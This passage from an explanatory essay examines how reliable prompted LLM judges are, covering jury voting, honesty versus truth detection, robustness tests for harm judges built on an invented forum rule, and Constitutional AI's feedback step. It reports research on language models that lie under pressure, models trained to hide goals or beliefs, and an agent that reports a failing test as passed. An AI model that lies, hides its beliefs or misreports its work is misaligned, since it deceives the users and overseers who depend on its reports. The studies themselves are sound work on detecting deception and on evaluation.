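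Tone can also be a statistical clue, since rude posts may break the rules more often than polite ones. But once a judge has found that a post mentions ale, or that it only asks how to oil a lock, the tone doesn't affect whether the post breaks the forum's rule. An operator who wants tone to count should state in the definition which tone counts and towards whom.

### Juries of judges

If judges respond to style differently, a majority vote could cancel some of their errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three juries, and the best combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these models partly because Claude and Llama preferred answers in opposite positions. The jury was much less sensitive to style than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. Its members had also done well on the same tests, so the jury might do worse on new ones.

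A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the preferred reply in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The judges were right 71 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote would have been right about 80 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right 68 per cent of the time. The three judges were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

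*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the source of the earlier estimate that nine judges amount to two independent votes, found the same problem on tasks unrelated to safety. On one dataset, the full panel scored 77.7 per cent and its best member 84.2. On another, when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Schwinn and colleagues also found safety judges that were almost unanimous, and consistently wrong, about certain requests.

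Adding judges of a different kind may help more than adding judges from another company. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller open ones, the jury was worth about 3.1 independent judges on the safety dataset, compared with 2.0 for the six alone. Accuracy rose from 67.3 to 71.3 per cent. That is still only about the average accuracy of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judging alone, and the jury requires 11 calls per item.

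For a forum worried about style, which weaknesses the jurors have matters more than how many jurors there are. HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard all became more lenient towards stories, so a jury of those three would probably have the same weakness. Replacing one of them with Llama Guard 3 would help only on stories that at least one of the other two also judged correctly.

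## Judging honesty from examples

Suppose the forum opens a marketplace and adds a rule against lying to buyers. A member writes, "The brakes on this bike work." If the brakes are broken, the sentence is false, but the seller has lied only if they believed it was false. A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, whether or not it is true. A post usually contains enough information to judge harm, but judging honesty also requires information about the author.

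Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, built a collection of texts called DeFaBel around this difference. People wrote arguments meant to convince a reader, some for claims they believed and some for claims they did not, and reported their beliefs.

| | The author believes it | The author disbelieves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True: camels store fat in their humps | Honest | Dishonest |
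| False: camels store water in their humps | Honest but mistaken | Dishonest |

An operator who collects examples of honest and dishonest posts will probably find mostly true posts that the seller believed and false posts that the seller didn't believe. These examples fit a rule about truth as well as one about honesty, and more examples of the same two kinds would not help distinguish the rules. If the honest sellers also happen to write confidently and the liars hedge, the examples fit a rule about tone too.

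As with the alcohol rule, an ordinary test set can hide the problem. A judge that only checks facts will misjudge every honest mistake and every true statement the writer believes is false. If these make up ten of 100 test posts, the judge can still score 90 per cent.

Adding examples of honest mistakes and disbelieved truths would show the judge which distinction the operator means, but not what the next author believes. If a share p of the people who write a given sentence believe it, and the judge sees only that sentence, then

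highest possible accuracy = the larger of p and 1 − p

If 80 per cent of sellers who write "The brakes on this bike work" believe it, a judge's best policy is to answer "honest" every time. It will be right 80 per cent of the time but catch no lies. It can do better only if liars word their posts differently or it has other evidence.

### Judging from the text alone

Velutharambath and colleagues tested whether prompted judges can find such differences in wording. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the judges on DeFaBel's English texts and on two older collections, one of opinions on controversial topics and one of statements on topics their writers chose. Each test set was about half deceptive.

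| Judge and prompt | DeFaBel | Opinions | Free topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed instructions | 46.7 | 66.4 | 65.3 |
| with four random examples | 45.3 | 67.4 | 67.9 |
| with four examples of similar meaning | 48.7 | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detailed instructions | 52.0 | 61.4 | 65.4 |
| with four random examples | 50.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| with four examples of similar meaning | 49.3 | 74.2 | 70.7 |

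The DeFaBel results are all consistent with guessing, since the test set seems to have had only 150 texts, few enough that chance alone could move a score by about 8 points. Examples helped on the other two collections, by almost 19 points in one case. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that those collections contain stylistic patterns that happen to match the labels. If so, the examples taught the judges how liars in one dataset write, which may not help them detect lies elsewhere.

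Changing the instructions mostly shifted the threshold for calling a text deceptive. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified 9 per cent of the deceptive DeFaBel texts and 84 per cent of the honest ones. With detailed instructions, it correctly identified 23 per cent and 71 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 46.7 per cent with both prompts. Larger models did not do substantially better.

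The judges were told in the simple prompt that intention matters more than factual accuracy. But when Mistral-7B missed a deceptive text, it often explained that the claims were accurate, the tone was honest or the author was expressing a personal conviction. The paper includes four arguments about camels, one for each cell of the table above, and Mistral labeled all four truthful. It accepted both the claim that humps hold fat and the claim that they hold water, so it wasn't reliably checking the facts either.

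In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) gave three models two to ten examples. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 79.6 per cent on courtroom testimony and 74.5 per cent on hotel reviews, but only 55.7 per cent on people describing acquaintances they liked or disliked. People are about 54 per cent accurate at detecting lies.

The two higher scores may partly reflect how those datasets were labelled. The courtroom labels come from verdicts, which record what a court decided rather than what a witness believed. The fake hotel reviews came from paid writers and the real ones from travel sites, so a few-shot judge could learn to tell the sources apart. When the program retrieved the ten nearest reviews for a fake one, about seven were also fake, so the judge could do well by copying the most common label.

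The models' explanations also suggest that they relied on style. Llama 3.1 8B cited vagueness for 16 of the descriptions of acquaintances and called all 16 deceptive, but 11 were honest. Hesitation and filler words were other common stated reasons for a verdict of deception. Llama wrote its explanations after its verdicts, so they may not give the real reasons.

Describing the signs of deception can help on a particular dataset. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), four models had an average F1 of only 0.48 on fake hotel reviews without such descriptions, and all four improved when the prompt described how fake reviews differ from real ones. But a traditional classifier reached 0.88. As the title indicates, "Chicago" was one of the words that predicted a fake review, a clue that would be useless for judging the bike seller.

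### From TruthfulQA to MASK

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced an early automatic judge along with a benchmark of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The judge was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to predict how people would rate an answer's truthfulness. It matched human ratings 90 to 96 per cent of the time on validation data, 90 per cent on answers from a different family of models and 89.5 per cent on answers written by people. These are good results, but the judge rates truth rather than honesty, so it would give a sincere misconception and a deliberate lie the same label.

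Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. For a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent", the procedure is:

1. Give the model a scenario that creates pressure to say something false about the proposition, and record its statement.
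2. Ask about the proposition three times in neutral prompts. If it has a yes-or-no answer, ask two related questions as well.
3. Have a judge model read the answers and record which version of the proposition each one supports, if any.
4. Have a program compare the statement with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs go into separate categories.

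The judge therefore never decides whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues considered asking a judge directly whether the statement matched the belief, but found this unreliable. When they did the judge's part by hand for 150 examples, the final results matched those obtained with the judge 86.4 per cent of the time. This comparison checks how well the judge reads the answers, but not whether the neutral answers reveal what the model believes.

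MASK's results show that one model can have more accurate beliefs than another and still lie more often. GPT-4o had accurate beliefs on 78.6 per cent of the propositions and lied on 44.5 per cent, compared with 33.6 and 21.5 per cent for Llama 2 7B. A truth judge would score GPT-4o much higher, but an honesty judge would score Llama higher. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Small models more often had no consistent belief, which does not count as lying, but the correlation with honesty was still negative, though weaker, after Ren and colleagues excluded those cases.

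Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that some of the responses MASK counts as lies may be acting. In one scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. MASK would count this as a lie, though an actor who says false lines is not deceiving the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the newer and larger models mostly called them implausible.

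Ren and colleagues have some evidence for their view. When they asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, its reports of whether it had lied matched MASK's labels 83.6 per cent of the time. But an actor who was no longer in character would also admit that the lines were false, so this does not settle the objection.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning. They think Gemini's belief had probably changed. If so, its claim to be Qwen was honest even though it was false.

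### What newer lie judges see

Three papers from 2026 compare prompted judges with human labels. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* covers agents that may have a reason to mislead. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses truthful and deceptive replies from the DolusChat dataset. *Confidently Deceptive* examines how deception relates to confidence.

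| Study | Human labels | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* | Consensus of two people on 60 items, from the dialogue and relevant policy facts | 92.8%, kappa 0.82 |
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight* | One person on 50 items | 86%, kappa 0.72 |
| *Confidently Deceptive* | Majority label, leaving out items marked unclear | F1 of 0.92 on deceptive items |

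Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance would produce 50 per cent agreement, correcting 86 per cent for chance gives (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.72. The samples are small, and the 95 per cent interval for that 86 per cent runs from 76 to 94. A more basic limit is that neither the judge nor the annotators could see the models' beliefs. High agreement shows that a judge reads a dialogue much as people do, but both could make the same mistake. *Confidently Deceptive* notes that its responses have no ground-truth label for deception.

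In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to make better labels. They trained 13 models to hide something and discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. One model reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, saw the reasoning and the reply but not any system prompt telling the model to lie.

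The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it passed. Three detectors that used models' internal activations or answer probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the judge, because they had selected for beliefs that a reader could find in the reasoning. The result shows that a judge can often recognise a lie when the belief is written in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence about how a judge would do with models that do not write their beliefs down.

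The labels in earlier work may be less reliable. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained by other researchers to lie or hide things, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. This makes it hard to interpret benchmarks such as Liars' Bench (2025), on which two earlier kinds of detector were often close to chance. Liars' Bench did, however, verify beliefs for its own models.

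Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, classify lies by where the evidence for them is. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as when an agent sees a test fail and reports that it passed. An introspective falsehood can be identified only with further knowledge of the model. They trained two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One denial was honest and the other was a lie, but their text was structurally identical. A detector that read the models' internal activations could tell the denials apart almost perfectly, but no judge could do so from the text alone.

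Their training dataset has 163,016 transcripts labelled for contextual falsehoods. When given a definition of such falsehoods, Claude Fable 5 disagreed with an estimated 0.74 per cent of the labels. High agreement was likely because model judges had already filtered the dataset, but the result fits the view that judging honesty is much easier when the transcript contains the evidence.

### Evidence of belief or more examples

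No study seems to have given the same judge the same statements with more examples in one prompt and evidence of belief in another. The existing results favour providing evidence. Four examples changed accuracy on DeFaBel by no more than about 3 points, while judges that could read a model's reasoning, or its answers to neutral questions, did far better than chance. However, those judges worked on different texts, and some were much stronger models than the ones tested on DeFaBel.

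Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used other models' answers as another kind of evidence. Their method scores an answer by how much it helps a small model predict the others' answers. With a model of 135 million weights, it identified deceptive answers better than an ordinary judge with 7 billion weights when the deceptive model was much larger than either. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. But the deceptive models had instructions to deceive, so most of their lies were probably also false, and the experiment does not show that the method can distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

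There also seem to be no tests of honesty judges that swap the example labels, replace a definition of honesty with one of truth, or rewrite a statement in another style while keeping the author's belief fixed. The following predictions are therefore extrapolated from harm judges. A few examples probably won't override a model's existing idea of honesty, particularly if that idea is close to factual accuracy. Neutral labels with the rule spelled out might help, because "honest" and "truthful" overlap in ordinary use. A confident or apologetic tone could well change verdicts, as it does for some harm judges.

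The marketplace operator can use examples to show the judge how to use evidence of what a seller believes. In this invented prompt, two sellers write the same sentence.

```
Rule: A post is a LIE if the seller states something that they
believe to be false. An honest mistake is NOT A LIE. If there is
no evidence of what the seller believes, answer UNKNOWN.
```

Earlier message from the seller: The brakes failed again today.
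Post: The brakes on this bike work.
Label: LIE

Earlier message from the seller: The shop says the brakes are fine.
Post: The brakes on this bike work.
Label: NOT A LIE

Earlier message from the seller: none
Post: The brakes on this bike work.
Label: UNKNOWN
```

Because the posts are identical, neither tone nor the likely truth of the claim can explain the different labels. The judge could still learn a shortcut, such as answering LIE whenever an earlier message mentions a fault, so the operator should add an example in which the seller reported a fault and then had it repaired. Another example could have a seller who says the brakes work but believes they are broken, when they do work, to show that a true statement can be a lie.

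Most sellers will not have left such evidence, so the judge should often answer UNKNOWN. If the forum mainly wants to protect buyers, it may do better to ban false claims about goods, whether or not the seller knew they were false. A moderator can check a claim about brakes by asking for a test, without finding out what the seller believed.

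## How to test what a judge is following

Researchers usually validate a harm judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) did this in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a study of how models handle harmful questions in eight languages. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote. The researchers compared these verdicts with human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies in each language, and agreement averaged about 94 per cent.

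### What 94 per cent agreement leaves open

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, so 94 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.88. That is a good result, but it averages over languages and does not separate missed harm from false alarms.

The difference matters because harm is usually much rarer than in a balanced sample. In one of the study's experiments, the judges flagged only 4.71 per cent of a model's Arabic replies, or about 47 in 1,000. The researchers appear to have used the judges' own verdicts to choose the 200 replies. If 6 per cent of the flags and 6 per cent of the passes were wrong, 44 of the 47 flags would be right, but 57 of the 953 replies that passed would be harmful, so the judges would have caught fewer than half of the harmful replies. The 94 per cent agreement would also fit a case where all the errors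 were false alarms and the judges caught every harmful reply.

A validator should report the false negative and false positive rates separately, as Eiras and colleagues do, and should break both down by type of harm. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, none of the seven judges had both the lowest false negative rate and the lowest false positive rate on disguised requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges recognised explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe financial advice.

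Agreement with annotators also does not show what the judges followed. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's prompt had no examples or detailed policy, only a question about whether an answer met "ethical and safety standards" and an instruction to count refusals and nonsense as safe. The 94 per cent agreement therefore mainly shows that the models' prior concept of harm was close to the annotators'. That may have been enough for their study, but not for a forum that bans any mention of alcohol.

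### Preparing the posts

The forum's operator needs posts on which the possible influences favour different labels. A useful test set has four groups:

- ordinary posts, on which the rule and the usual idea of harm agree
- posts on which they disagree, such as the home-brewing question
- similar posts that do not break the rule, such as a question about alcohol-free ginger beer
- posts whose correct label the moderators dispute

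The ginger beer posts are necessary because a judge that flagged everything about drinks would get all the alcohol posts right. If a policy allows something that models usually treat as harmful, the second group should also include posts of that kind.

At least two moderators should label the posts without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Who Judges the Judges?* uses a third label, "disputed", for replies without a clear answer. A label like this lets the operator count flips on clear and disputed posts separately. A flip on a disputed post may reflect real uncertainty, but a clear post should get the same verdict whenever the policy is the same.

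The operator should also record unreadable answers as a separate outcome. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy, Gemini-3-Flash often produced answers their program could not read. Its flip rate above the noise floor was 7.6 per cent without those answers and 26.6 per cent with each one counted as a flip.

### The tests, in order

Each test changes one thing and uses the same posts as the original prompt, except where the posts themselves change.

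1. Run the original prompt at least five times on every post to measure the noise floor.
2. Reorder the examples. Include one order that ends on a SAFE example and one that ends on an UNSAFE example.
3. Reword the instructions without changing the rule. Ask people who did not write the new version to check that it has the same meaning, including its exceptions and its default verdict.
4. Replace SAFE and UNSAFE with neutral labels such as A and B throughout the prompt. Keep the rest of the rule as it is, so that any change comes from the names.
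5. Swap the labels on the examples, first with the written rule in place and then without it. For the second comparison, also run the correct labels without the rule.
6. Change the definition. For the forum, this means deleting the alcohol clause and removing the wine example from both versions of the prompt. The verdict should change on harmless posts about alcohol and stay the same on all others.
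7. Replace the policy with an unrelated one, for example a rule that only posts about ball sports are UNSAFE, and remove the examples. Include sports posts, ordinary posts and harmful posts. The harmful posts are SAFE under this rule.
8. Rewrite the posts in other styles, such as a polite question, a rude one and a story. Ask moderators to label the new versions without seeing the originals.
9. Compare the judge with a simple program that copies the label of the most similar example. If the judge retrieves several examples for each post, the program should use the most common label among them.

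The rewording test should include a version that moves the policy's exceptions. In Weng and colleagues' test, moving them to the start of the policy flipped up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond the noise floor, although three annotators had checked the rewordings on six points and all had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. Of the three kinds of rewording that kept the meaning, this was the most disruptive for three of the five judges, but it caused no excess flips for GPT-5.6-sol.

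Another useful test is to add a line with no bearing on the rule. In the same study, adding version numbers and notes about a review committee flipped 2.5 to 10.5 per cent of verdicts, mostly from SAFE to UNSAFE. Those figures do not appear to have the noise floor subtracted, so noise may account for part of them.

For the changed definition, the operator needs a second figure besides steerability:

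unwanted change rate = changes on posts whose label should stay ÷ all such posts

In tests by Alloula and colleagues, judges changed many more verdicts under new policies when the labels were neutral, but the changes were not always improvements. For replies in the multilingual dataset under the stricter policy, the judges' balanced accuracy was 68.4 per cent with the safety labels and 49.4 per cent with the neutral prompt.

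### Measuring the noise floor

Setting a model's temperature to zero reduces noise but does not always remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, this change lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent.

The noise floor also varies greatly between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on comparisons of chatbot replies, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 per cent of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5 to 10 per cent. The way cloud servers group requests may be one cause, but Ayyagari did not test this. Neither study used harm verdicts, so a test of harm judges still needs its own measurement of the noise floor.

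Suppose the operator runs a post R times and the judge answers UNSAFE k times. The share of pairs of runs that disagree is

noise for one post = 2 × k × (R − k) ÷ (R × (R − 1))

The noise floor is the average noise over all posts. If a judge splits four to one over five runs, the noise for that post is 2 × 4 × 1 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent. If one post in ten splits like this and the others never change, the noise floor is 4 per cent. The average doesn't show how uneven the noise is, so the operator should also list the unstable posts. Ayyagari found a flip rate of 4.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark, but about 40 per cent on the items where its verdict changed at all.

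Weng and colleagues subtract the noise floor from the flip rate of each changed prompt:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the change − noise floor

Over three kinds of rewording, GPT-5.4-mini had a flip rate of roughly 8 per cent and Gemini-3-Flash roughly 9 per cent, so the two judges would seem almost equally sensitive to wording. After subtracting each judge's noise floor, the excess was 1.1 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini (noise floor 6.8 per cent) and 7.6 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash (noise floor 1.1 per cent).

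Alloula and colleagues instead run each prompt five times and compare the majority verdicts. This removes much of the noise and makes a small effect easier to see. But a forum that runs its judge only once per post will still get that noise, so it should also calculate the flip rate between single runs.

### Why total accuracy can hide flips

When a change to the prompt corrects some verdicts and spoils others, the two effects can cancel out in total accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) show how often this happens in current models. They put about 10,000 tokens (word-pieces) of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

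For each question i, they calculated

Δᵢ = accuracy with the extra text − accuracy without it

The average of Δᵢ is the change in overall accuracy, where gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The researchers measured instability as the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of each change regardless of direction. They also measured worst-tail degradation, the average loss on the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. Random variation would make these last two measures positive even if the extra text had no effect, so the researchers used the runs without extra text to estimate that contribution and subtracted it.

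These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in total accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
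| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's total accuracy did not change, because gains on other questions offset a loss of almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so an operator cannot reuse a list of fragile posts from tests of another judge. Changes tended to be larger on questions where a model was already uncertain, but the correlation was only about 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty and change in separate runs. Uncertainty did not predict whether the change would help or hurt.

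The questions had correct answers and did not involve judging harm, so the effect may be larger or smaller for harm judges. But the same cancellation could affect published checks of such judges. Alloula and colleagues tried three rewordings of their prompt and concluded that most judges were robust to style because their accuracy stayed nearly constant. Accuracy would also stay nearly constant if many verdicts flipped but the flips cancelled out. The flip rate for each rewording would show whether this happened.

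### A paired comparison on the alcohol posts

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the operator collects 400 harmless posts that mention alcohol, including the home-brewing question, all of which are UNSAFE under the forum's rule. The operator runs the judge on them twice, first with the original prompt, which ends on the SAFE example about lamb, and then with the examples reversed, so that the prompt ends on the UNSAFE example about opening a lock.

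| | Reversed order: UNSAFE | Reversed order: SAFE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original order: UNSAFE | 262 | 8 |
| Original order: SAFE | 22 | 108 |

The home-brewing question is one of the 22 posts that changed from SAFE to UNSAFE, and eight posts changed the other way. The flip rate is therefore 30 out of 400, or 7.5 per cent, while accuracy rose only from 67.5 to 71 per cent.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction. It ignores the 370 posts whose verdict stayed the same and compares the two kinds of flip:

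statistic = (22 − 8)² ÷ (22 + 8) = 196 ÷ 30 = 6.5

If the order had no effect, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. An exact calculation gives a probability of about 1.6 per cent for a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8. Accuracy rises by 3.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.8 to 6.2.

The test is more precise because it uses the same posts for both orders. If the operator had used a different set of 400 posts for each order and found the same two accuracies, the interval would have run from about −3 to 10 points, and the effect of the order would have been unclear.

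Ending on an UNSAFE example may have raised the score on these posts by making the judge more likely to answer UNSAFE to anything, rather than better at applying the alcohol rule. To check, the operator should run both orders on posts that break no rule, including the ginger beer question. If false alarms rise there too, the new order has shifted the judge's general threshold for answering UNSAFE.

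With 15 flips in each direction, McNemar's statistic would be zero even though 30 verdicts had changed. To test whether reordering causes more flips than noise does, the operator can apply the same formula to the flips themselves. Suppose 12 posts flip when the original prompt runs again, and six of these also flip after the reordering. Then 24 posts flip only after the reordering and six flip only in the rerun, so the statistic is (24 − 6)² ÷ 30, or 10.8, which clearly shows that reordering causes flips beyond those from noise.

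### Reading the results together

The next table shows what to expect if a judge follows only one of the four possible influences. "Few flips" means the number of flips does not clearly exceed the noise floor.

| Test | Supplied definition | Prior concept of harm | Surface of the prompt | Surface of the post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reordered examples or reworded instructions | Few flips | Few flips | Many flips | Few flips |
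| Neutral labels | Few flips | Few flips, and alcohol posts still pass | Many flips | Few flips |
| Swapped labels, with the rule in place | Few flips | Few flips | Many flips, often towards the label of a similar or recent example | Few flips |
| Changed definition | The required changes and few others | Required changes missing | Changes on the wrong posts as well | Required changes missing |
| Ball-sports policy | Correct verdicts | Harmful posts still flagged | Errors that vary with layout and wording | Alarming or rude posts still flagged |
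| Restyled posts | Few flips | Few flips | Few flips | Many flips |
| Program that copies the nearest label | Judge is right where the program is wrong | Judge is right on ordinary harm only | Judge makes the same errors as the program | No consistent relation |

No single row of the table shows what a judge is following. A judge that ignores the policy will easily pass the rewording test, as Weng and colleagues point out, so that test is informative only when combined with one that changes the definition. Real judges also mix the influences, and the mixture may differ between types of post, so the operator should fill in the table separately for alcohol, ordinary harm and any other part of the policy that matters.

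The swapped-label test is the easiest to misread, because low sensitivity to the swap is clearly good only when the policy matches the judge's prior concept of harm. When the policy differs from that concept, low sensitivity may mean that the judge cannot learn the policy from correct examples either. But a judge that labels the alcohol posts correctly despite swapped examples may be following the written rule, which is what the operator wants.

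The operator can use the home-brewing question to distinguish these cases by changing the label on the wine example from UNSAFE to SAFE and leaving the rule in place. If the verdict on home brewing is UNSAFE both times, the judge is probably using the rule, and deleting the rule should then change the verdict. If the verdict is SAFE both times, neither the rule nor the example has enough influence to produce an UNSAFE verdict. If it changes from UNSAFE to SAFE, the example matters more than the rule. One post could produce any of these results by chance, so the operator needs to repeat the comparison on many alcohol posts.

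Some combinations of results remain ambiguous even in a large test.

| Result | Possible explanations | What to try next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change causes flips | A steady concept of harm, or a judge that nearly always gives the same label | Compare the two error rates |
| The judge applies the ball-sports rule but not the alcohol rule | The prior concept overrides the alcohol rule, or the rule gets lost in a longer policy | Ask about alcohol alone in a separate prompt |
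| Swapped labels change many verdicts | The judge has learned the reversed rule, or it copies the label of similar examples | Use posts that resemble an UNSAFE example but are SAFE, such as the ginger beer question |
| The judge agrees with the copying program | It copies labels, or both are right for different reasons | Look only at posts where the nearest example has the wrong label |
| Restyling changes many verdicts | The judge reacts to style, or the rewrite changed the content | Have moderators compare each changed post with its original |
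| Rewording and a changed definition cause similar numbers of flips | The judge cannot tell the two changes apart, or the new wording changed the rule by accident | Check whether the flips from the new definition fall on the required posts |

Weng and colleagues combine several of these results in one score from 0 to 1, but the score can mislead. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips after rewording and changed its verdicts in the right direction when the policy became more lenient. It still scored only 0.54, which they class as "fragile", because 31 per cent of its flips were on clear cases. This percentage is a share of all flips, so it can be high even if the flips are few or come from noise. An operator can better see what to fix from the separate results.

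### How many posts and how many versions

The number of posts needed depends on the smallest effect that would matter. Weng and colleagues calculated that 200 items gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an excess flip rate of 7 per cent. With 300 items, they had a better than 85 per cent chance of detecting an excess rate of 5 per cent.

Detecting a small shift in accuracy takes more posts. If 7.5 per cent of verdicts flip, as in the invented example, the operator would need about 480 posts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of 3.5 percentage points, and about 1,470 for a shift of 2 points.

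When no verdict flips, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the flip rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of posts, or about 10 per cent for 30 posts and 0.75 per cent for 400.

When the definition of harm changes, only the posts whose label should change count towards steerability. If a judge makes seven of ten required changes, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. If it makes 70 of 100, the interval runs from about 60 to 79 per cent. An operator with time to label only a few hundred posts should therefore include about 100 on which the rule and the prior concept give different labels, even if such posts are rare on the forum.

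Those 100 posts have to be different. A question about brewing ale and its polite, rude and narrative versions count as one post. Posts from the same thread may also share a subject and a style. The operator can allow for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole threads, with repeats allowed, recalculating the result for each sample and using the spread of the results as the margin of error.

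Testing many prompts can also produce apparent effects by luck. If 12 changes have no real effect and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent, assuming the comparisons are independent. One correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 12, which lowers it to about 0.4 per cent. The result for the reversed examples, at 1.6 per cent, would then count as clear evidence only if the operator had planned that comparison as the main one. The other comparisons can still suggest what to test on new posts.

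A related problem is that the highest-scoring of many prompts tends to look more accurate than it is. If 12 prompts are equally accurate and any two of them differ on 7.5 per cent of 400 posts, the one with the highest score will look about 1.6 percentage points better than it is, on average, because it was the luckiest. To avoid this, the operator should choose the prompt on one set of posts and report its accuracy on another.

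Most forums can afford the whole procedure. It takes 18 runs, or 7,200 calls for 400 posts: five for the original prompt, two for the orders, three for the rewordings, one for neutral labels, three for swapped labels, one for the new definition, one for the unrelated policy and two for the restyled versions. An operator with a smaller budget should begin with the noise floor and the changed definition, since together they show whether the judge applies the alcohol rule at all.

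The results apply only to the model and policy that the operator tested. Weng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges under their main policy and the highest under a second one. They recommend publishing the model version, date, number of reruns and method of reading answers with the results. A forum that changes its model or rewrites its rule should at least repeat the noise-floor and definition tests before using the judge again.

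## What judge errors do to training and safety scores

When a forum's judge makes a mistake, one post wrongly stays up or comes down. When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, a mistake the judge makes repeatedly can become part of how the model behaves. In published safety scores, the judge's errors can make one model look safer than another that is equally safe.

### Constitutional AI's feedback step

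Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten versions. A prompted judge, which they call the feedback model, entered at the second stage:

1. The model from the first stage writes two replies to a request meant to elicit harm.
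2. The feedback model reads a few worked examples, then the conversation, a principle for choosing the less harmful reply, and the two replies as options (A) and (B).
3. A program takes the probabilities of the two answers and scales them to add up to 1.
4. A preference model learns to score replies, using these probabilities as its targets.
5. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant so that its replies get higher scores.

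If the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.45 and (B) 0.15, the targets are 0.75 and 0.25. Bai and colleagues found that these graded targets worked much better than treating every answer as certain, though they describe this as a qualitative impression.

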